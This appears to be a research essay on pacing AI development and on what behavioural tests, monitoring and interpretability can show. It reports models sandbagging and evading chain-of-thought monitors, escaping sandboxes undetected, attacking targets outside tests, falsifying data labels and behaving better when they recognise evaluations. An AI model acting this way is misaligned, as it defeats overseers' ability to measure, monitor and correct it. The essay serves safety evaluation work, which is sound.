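IFP therefore proposes "if-then" pacing. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. The company could spread the benefits by serving more users and developing new applications. It could make automation safer through research on the models or through stronger defences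 in society, for example against cyberattacks. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

IFP's proposal would send much of the computing power to the same places as Larsen and Dean's cap, but it would leave companies alone until they crossed a threshold and then restrict only dangerous activities. This answers the complaint that a cap would restrict harmless research, but it again means slowing down only when danger is close. IFP doesn't give figures for the thresholds, and companies have already found it hard to tell whether AI has doubled the pace of their progress. The trigger would still be easier to apply than a safety case, because it depends on what a company is doing with AI and not on whether a particular model has hidden aims.

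Amodei also proposes a trigger, but his depends on safety. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers this to caps on computing power. His approach would reward companies for safety work and leave harmless research alone, but someone would have to decide whether the improvements were enough. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. That would make the decisions more orderly but would not supply the evidence that Westover says is missing.

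His proposed waiting period requires less judgement because it would apply to any model significantly more capable than earlier ones. Regulators would have to measure a model's capabilities but not its aims. Lifland welcomes the waiting period and wants it to be longer. He also supports giving the government power to block models, even though he expects its decisions to be contested, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

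## What clean and failed behavioural tests prove

Supporters of the three positions disagree partly about how much a developer can learn by testing a model. A company that continues on partial evidence relies on clean results, meaning tests in which the model did nothing dangerous. Some models recognise when they are being tested, which is a separate problem. Even if a model never does, there is a calculable limit to what clean results can prove.

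### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

After n clean runs, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a result would be surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

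p ≈ 3/n.

The formula gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication still can't rule out a rate of 1 in 100.

If a model passes 10,000 test runs without a failure, its probability of failure per run, p, could still be as high as 0.0003. If people then use the model a billion times, it could fail up to 300,000 times. The true number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish between these cases.

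| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To get the bound down to one in a billion, a developer needs three billion clean runs. If each run took an hour and 10,000 ran at once without a break, that would take about 34 years.

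Clean results still have value, as Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* using AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would refuse all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that complied once in 1,000 requests would pass 59% of the time, and one that complied once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. Ruling out a 1% failure rate may be enough for rude or mildly harmful answers, but sabotage of a successor's training might need to happen only once to do serious damage.

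The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't, because test writers produce many variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a mild correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces 10,000 runs to the equivalent of about 2,900 independent ones, which raises the bound to roughly one in 1,000.

Safety reports rarely give readers the numbers they need for this calculation. In nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that developers count different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks that the model had attempted 30 times each. OpenAI's finding that Astra never targeted the security infrastructure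 in its honeypot tests needs the same scrutiny, because zero cases in 100 tests would still be consistent with a rate of 3%.

### What engineers do about very reliable software

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. They calculated that a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

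In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester should expect after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand can be more confident, but very little of that confidence comes from the test.

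Fixing the faults that testers find isn't enough to show that a system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours before it no longer count in full as evidence. Retraining a model after a failed test carries the same risk, and is much less precise than changing a line of code.

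Engineers therefore look for evidence besides testing:

- They change as little as possible from a design that has already proved itself.
- They keep the design simple.
- They prove mathematically that the program matches its specification.
- They have separate teams write separate versions, so that one can catch another's mistakes.
- They add a separate, simpler safety system.

Littlewood and Strigini found limits to most of these. Separate versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a proof applies to a description of the world that may be wrong. A good track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, it still has a one in twelve chance of failing next time.

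The safest course is to design a system that doesn't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. If a plant needed more reliability than that, its other safety mechanisms had to provide it.

Only some of this carries over to frontier models. These models are not simple, and nobody has specified good behaviour precisely enough to prove that a model meets the specification. Developers do rely on small changes from trusted designs, as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, but a model that has just crossed a capability threshold differs from its predecessors in the capability that makes it dangerous. Separate safety systems carry over best. A developer following the nuclear example would assume that its model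 sometimes fails and build barriers that still work when it does.

Faster computers have made very large simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their earlier basic message still held, because such tests leave doubt about whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct. In tests of language models, the checker is usually another model. If it always misses one kind of dangerous act, even a billion clean results put no upper limit on how often that act occurs.

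### When tests don't resemble use

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if real use is similar to the situations from which the tester drew the runs. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of the queries weren't deliberate attacks, so the benchmarks may still be a good sample of attacks, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

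OpenAI has tried to solve this by testing new models on real ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took anonymised conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, and whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did little better than chance, at 54%.

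Its estimates of actual rates were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on fixable differences between their test set-up and the live system. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

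New abilities are harder to test, because old conversations don't contain the requests that people will make once a model can do more. This problem is worst for a developer testing a model that has just crossed a threshold. For example, few people asked earlier models to find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended network, because those models would have failed.

Long tasks can fail even when each step is familiar. If testing shows that a model fails on at most 0.03% of single actions, a task of 1,000 actions could still go wrong 26% of the time (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰). The failure rate may also change during a task. An agent that has worked for 20 hours has accumulated notes, errors and half-finished plans that no short test includes. Butler and Finelli noted that if a program's failure rate changes during a mission, testers have to measure it separately at each stage, which takes even more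 testing than the figures above imply.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, before counting larger groups. For life-critical systems, NASA's *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, recommends keeping the number of interacting components low and their interactions simple enough to model. One reason the agent gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was that its peers were doing it, which could not have been a reason in a test of that agent alone.

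### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can learn more from each query by asking it many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows the dangerous behaviour. A model that refuses a query 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues estimate how high those probabilities will get.

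The method measures the elicitation probability of every query in a test set, takes the ten highest and fits a straight line to them on a suitably stretched scale. In an invented example, the one-in-100 query elicits the behaviour once in 10⁸ attempts, and the one-in-1,000 query once in 10⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the one-in-10,000 query will elicit the behaviour once in 10² attempts and the one-in-100,000 query once in ten. A test that asked each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have been clean.

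Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions, though only on multiple-choice questions.

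An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when there is no other estimate. But the largest simulated deployment was only about a thousand times the size of the test, and going from 10,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The line also depends on just ten points. The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails.

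Measuring small probabilities by repetition takes a lot of computation, so in most of these experiments Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same information. Later methods need less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects the count for the steering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues don't change the model, but use more of the computation on half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. All of these methods need someone to specify the failure in advance, so they are better suited to known kinds of misuse than to misalignment nobody has thought of.

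### A low score may mean a weak test

Solving a task in a capability test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt, more tools or more time. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation".

A model's test results can depend heavily on how much text it is allowed to process. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated cyberattacks, one of them a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and getting them took no special skill. In another set of cyber tests, AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens but acknowledged that it understated what the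 models could do. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the measure it used to compare them.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found elicitation mattered more than model version on some agent tasks. Some techniques also work much better than others. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability and then tried to recover it. Clever prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a coding task.

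"Threshold not crossed" therefore means that the model did not cross it with the prompts, tools and budget the testers used. Testers can rule the danger out only if they try at least as hard as anyone who will later use or steal the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for listing its elicitation techniques without showing that they match what attackers could do. Matching them may be impossible for a model whose parameters are public, because no developer can match the efforts of the entire research community, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out. Even a good test goes out of date when someone invents better tools, so Redwood suggests repeating it as methods improve.

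A pause rule can allow for this by requiring action before anyone has proved the model is dangerous. Anthropic acted without such proof when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

### What one failure proves

A failed capability test has none of these weaknesses. If a model breaks out of a hardened browser once, and the testers can reproduce it, the model has the ability, however many earlier runs were clean. Kaur expresses this as odds. If a testing procedure has only a 1% chance of wrongly reporting such a result for a model without the ability, the result multiplies the odds that the model has it by 100. When success is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, because a model with the ability would usually produce one too.

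One failure provides much less information about how often the model fails. A single failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, or between 2,500 and 560,000 failures in a billion uses. But a developer whose model has tried to sabotage its training doesn't need the exact rate to know that it should stop and investigate.

Kaur also shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure when both models being compared are known to fail sometimes and the only question is how often. In Kaur's example, one model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the other with 0.5%. In 520 requests, the first should comply about five times and the second about two or three times. If a tested model complies only once, it is probably the 0.5% model, and if it never complies, that is even more likely. For acts that a safe model should never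 commit, one failure remains the stronger evidence.

### Contrived scenarios and false alarms

Critics object that testers can make almost any model misbehave if the scenario is strange enough. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a search designed to find bad behaviour can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice and miss others that do. This hardly matters for capability tests, because an exploit that works demonstrates the capability even if the laboratory set-up is odd. But if a model blackmails a fictional executive in a story that leaves it no other option, the result may reflect the story more than the model's inclinations.

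False alarms also become more likely as a developer runs more tests. If each of 10,000 scenarios has one chance in 1,000 of making a harmless model look dangerous, the developer should expect about ten false alarms. A rule that halted work after any bad result would almost always halt work on a harmless model, and it would give developers a reason to run fewer and gentler tests.

Repeating a test rules out flukes, but a flawed scenario will keep producing the same false alarm, so testers should also change the details and see whether the behaviour persists. They can also check how plausible the scenario is. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) contains a scoring guide that gives top marks for believable names, a coherent backstory and tool results that look like those of real systems. It deducts marks for companies with names like "Tech Company" and for evidence that turns up too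 conveniently.

When a model fails a test, the most useful check is whether an acceptable model would fail it too. Suppose a scenario makes 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones misbehave. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If 85% of acceptable models also misbehave, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.06. Testers can estimate the rate for acceptable models by running the scenario on older models with long, harmless records, though a good record doesn't prove that a model is acceptable.

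On the same figures, a clean result could be strong evidence. If a team of expert attackers would expose 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable ones, the odds that a model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine when it gets through one such campaign. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean runs on a fixed set of prompts to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts try, because each attempt builds on the last.

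To know that a team catches 90% of dangerous models, someone has to test it on models known to be dangerous. For a dangerous capability, a developer can train a model to have the skill and see whether the team finds it. For a hidden aim, developers can test the team only on models with planted faults, which may be too easy to catch. Until better test models exist, one replicated, realistic dangerous act can justify halting, because the developer can investigate and restart if it was a false alarm. A single clean run doesn't justify continuing, and for rare catastrophic acts, neither does any number of clean runs a developer could practically do. A developer that wants to end a pause over misalignment will need evidence beyond more passed behavioural tests.

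## Whether models behave the same when they recognise a test

Test runs without failures put an upper bound on a model's failure rate in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as a company with an implausible name, and then behave better than usual. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

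Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. After 10,000 clean runs, the 3/n formula would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. But only the 1,000 runs that the model took for real are evidence about ordinary use, so the correct bound is 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, its clean runs set no bound, however many there are. Testers usually can't exclude the recognised runs, because they don't know which ones those are.

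### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

What a model writes during a test may not show whether it has recognised the test or whether recognising it changed its behaviour. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. The model told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." A remark like this gives researchers a reason to check the result, but the test is still valid if the model would have done the same thing anyway. The worst case for researchers is a model that recognises the test, writes nothing about it and behaves better than it otherwise would, because its record then looks exactly like that of a safe model.

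Models can also suspect a test where there isn't one. To find out whether a model can tell tests from real use, researchers have to show it both, because a model that called everything a test would score perfectly if shown only tests. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability. *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark for evaluation awareness in frontier models, followed in September 2026.

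### What the percentages count

The figures for the models of late 2026 range from under 10% to 96%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what each organisation counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two figures, one from OpenAI's replays of coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and one from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is from that model's system card, as quoted by cheema. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported AISI's result for a pre-release version of the same model in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

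| Model and tester | Rate | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI | 9.6% | Replayed coding tasks in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test |
| Astra, Apollo | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | Runs in six scenarios built to expose deception or sabotage, in which the model's reasoning expressed awareness of a test |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic | 43% | Audit transcripts in which a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model |
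| Mythos 5.2 (pre-release), AISI | 96% | Runs of one test in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |

The two rates for Mythos 5.2 are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic counted a transcript only if awareness of the test seemed to affect the model's behaviour, so the model may have recognised the test in many more than 43% of transcripts. AISI counted every run in which the model considered whether it was being tested, which could include runs in which it decided that the situation was real.

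Comparisons between models are safer when one organisation used the same measure for all of them. On Anthropic's measure, the rate was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, before it rose to 43%. Apollo found 27.7% for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, at the setting where Astra reached 41.1%. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in 2.8% of tasks. *Overview*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's later ones, because it includes cases where the thought made no difference.

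A test can be less informative when the model recognises it. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because it had only three days for testing and found high rates of test awareness.

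### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and keep everything else the same. One method is to find directions in the model's activations that represent being in a test, suppress them while the model works, and check whether it misbehaves more often. Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes similar work on Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic also looked for test awareness that the model had not put into words.

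If a model misbehaves more when researchers suppress its internal representation that it is being tested, its good record probably depended partly on recognising the test. Researchers still have to check that they haven't also suppressed something else, such as general caution. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, that is reassuring only if the suppression worked, because a model may represent "this is a test" in several ways and researchers may have found only one.

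A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models tended to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If a developer's tests were as recognisable as the task with that line added, they would have shown about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 did without it. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

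In November 2026, OpenAI researchers found that the wording of such a line may matter a great deal. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. peralice's line mentioned a purpose as well as a test, so the two results may be compatible.

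Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. A developer relying on these tests would therefore have thought its models less safe than they were. This is good evidence that models don't always behave better when tested. But future models may guess the purpose of a test correctly more often, and so look safer in it than they are.

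A failed test can also be harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt, these failures are much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

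But a model's belief that its targets are fake may be wrong. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them.

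Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the models were better trained or because they recognised the tests. Further good behaviour in similar tests couldn't settle the question, since both explanations predict it.

### Whether monitors notice sandbagging

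A model that recognises a capability test could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to stay below a threshold. To find out whether its monitors would notice, OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An AI monitor then read their chains of thought for signs of sandbagging. OpenAI scored the monitor on the questions the models normally answered correctly but got wrong when told to underperform.

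When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of the cases from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of those from Astra. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI also removed the instruction to sandbag from the record and tried the first layer of its live monitoring system, which checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. That layer caught 2.1% of cases on the programming tasks and almost none on the multiple-choice test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

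This is evidence that Astra can evade a monitor when told to, but not that it is inclined to. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning, without telling it to avoid detection, the monitor did about as well on the multiple-choice test as when Astra didn't know about the monitor. Still, a developer arguing that a model is below a threshold can no longer rely on such monitors to rule out sandbagging. It would need other methods, such as training the model further to bring out a hidden ability or detecting from its activations that it knows more than it writes.

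### The decline of readable reasoning

In 2025, monitoring a model's chain of thought looked like a way around these problems. Researchers from several companies and AISI argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers could check this written reasoning for signs that a model intended to misbehave, although some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes such monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

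AISI tested Mythos Preview in scenarios where it had already reasoned about sabotage and was continuing it. The model's reasoning conflicted with what it presented to users in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. Someone who read only the finished work could easily have thought it was harmless.

This kind of monitoring works only if the model has to write its reasoning down. To measure how much a model can do without writing, AISI gives it problems from mathematics competitions and allows no written working. It rates each problem by how long a strong student would need, then finds the difficulty at which the model solves half of the problems. In September 2026, AISI put this level at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if its training data included some of the problems. According to 凤凰网, the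 December findings put the level at about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for earlier models.

Noticing that a situation looks like a test is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. If so, a model like Astra could notice this without writing anything, and the absence of any written mention of a test would be weak evidence that it had not noticed.

Models are also gaining control over their written reasoning. Astra complied in 93% of samples when AISI told it to follow a rule about its chain of thought, such as leaving out certain content, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compliance was much lower over long stretches of reasoning.

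In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot. A monitor that had access to only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught them all.

Reading actions is not a complete substitute, though. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so these escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required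 the most complex actions. OpenAI's results are more encouraging. In OpenAI's tests without any instruction to evade monitoring, a monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is still useful for tasks that the model can't do without it. OpenAI had Astra secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job, and chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with the full record detected this every time, which is good evidence that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning inside ordinary text. But as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, they will be able to make more dangerous plans without leaving reasoning that a monitor can read.

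AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI might weaken. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

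### Pachocki's warning

OpenAI relied on the chain of thought more than on any other way of checking whether its alignment training worked. Its training rewards results but avoids rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warned that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

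- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, and wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. In the meantime, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) points out that the essay did not announce an immediate slowdown.

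Three days earlier, OpenAI had released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company justified the release mainly with tests in which Astra respected restrictions more often. Some of those results are the kind that evaluation awareness puts in doubt. OpenAI also promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. This resembles a pause rule, but OpenAI gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it.

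### Replaying real work

Developers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. OpenAI had replayed old ChatGPT conversations, and it applied the same method to 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another AI model simulating the responses from software tools. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and replayed records and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

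In these replays, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was about as large when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model wrote about a test, so those tasks don't explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without writing about them.

Astra may have noticed more than the realism check suggests. It showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI considers the realism check more informative because Astra might simply mention tests more often than those other models. But the judge in that check was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that may miss differences Astra notices. Like the ChatGPT simulations, the replays can't show what a model would do with a new kind of opportunity.

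Another approach is to accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same anyway. In a passage that cheema quotes from the constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, Anthropic asks the model to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this reliably, recognising a test would be harmless. To check that it does, a developer has to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in situations it believes are real. For common, minor faults, the developer can use records of ordinary work, and OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between tests and real use. But a developer can't safely wait for real cases of sabotage or attempted escape to accumulate.

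## What interpretability can and cannot establish today

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misaligned actions. It never took one, but in more than 80 scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the model's activations that seemed to carry this suspicion. Some were just the difference between its activations for a sentence calling the scenario fictional and for one calling it real. When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it took misaligned actions in 0–5% of scenarios at most settings, and in up to 8–9% at others. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

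The behavioural test alone gave a misbehaviour rate of zero. The internal experiment showed that this result depended partly on the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which more clean runs could not have revealed. The experiment did not establish why the suspicion mattered. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which had misbehaved about 11% of the time.

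### Probes

A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose in advance, such as whether a reply is deceptive. The hardest check is to try it on situations unlike those it was trained on. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes for an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tried them on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

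These rates are excellent, but deception may be rare in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million replies, it would catch 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. That is acceptable if a slower, more accurate check then reviews the alarms, but the probe would be useless as a rule for halting a model.

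A pattern that a probe finds in one dataset may also be missing from another. Henry cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which a neuron seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset. Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. Bailey and colleagues, whom Henry also cites, reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer controls its model's training, so it must avoid rewarding the model, even by accident, for getting past the probes the developer relies on.

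Probes are still among the most useful tools because they take little compute. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal as the model works. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

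### Dictionaries and circuits

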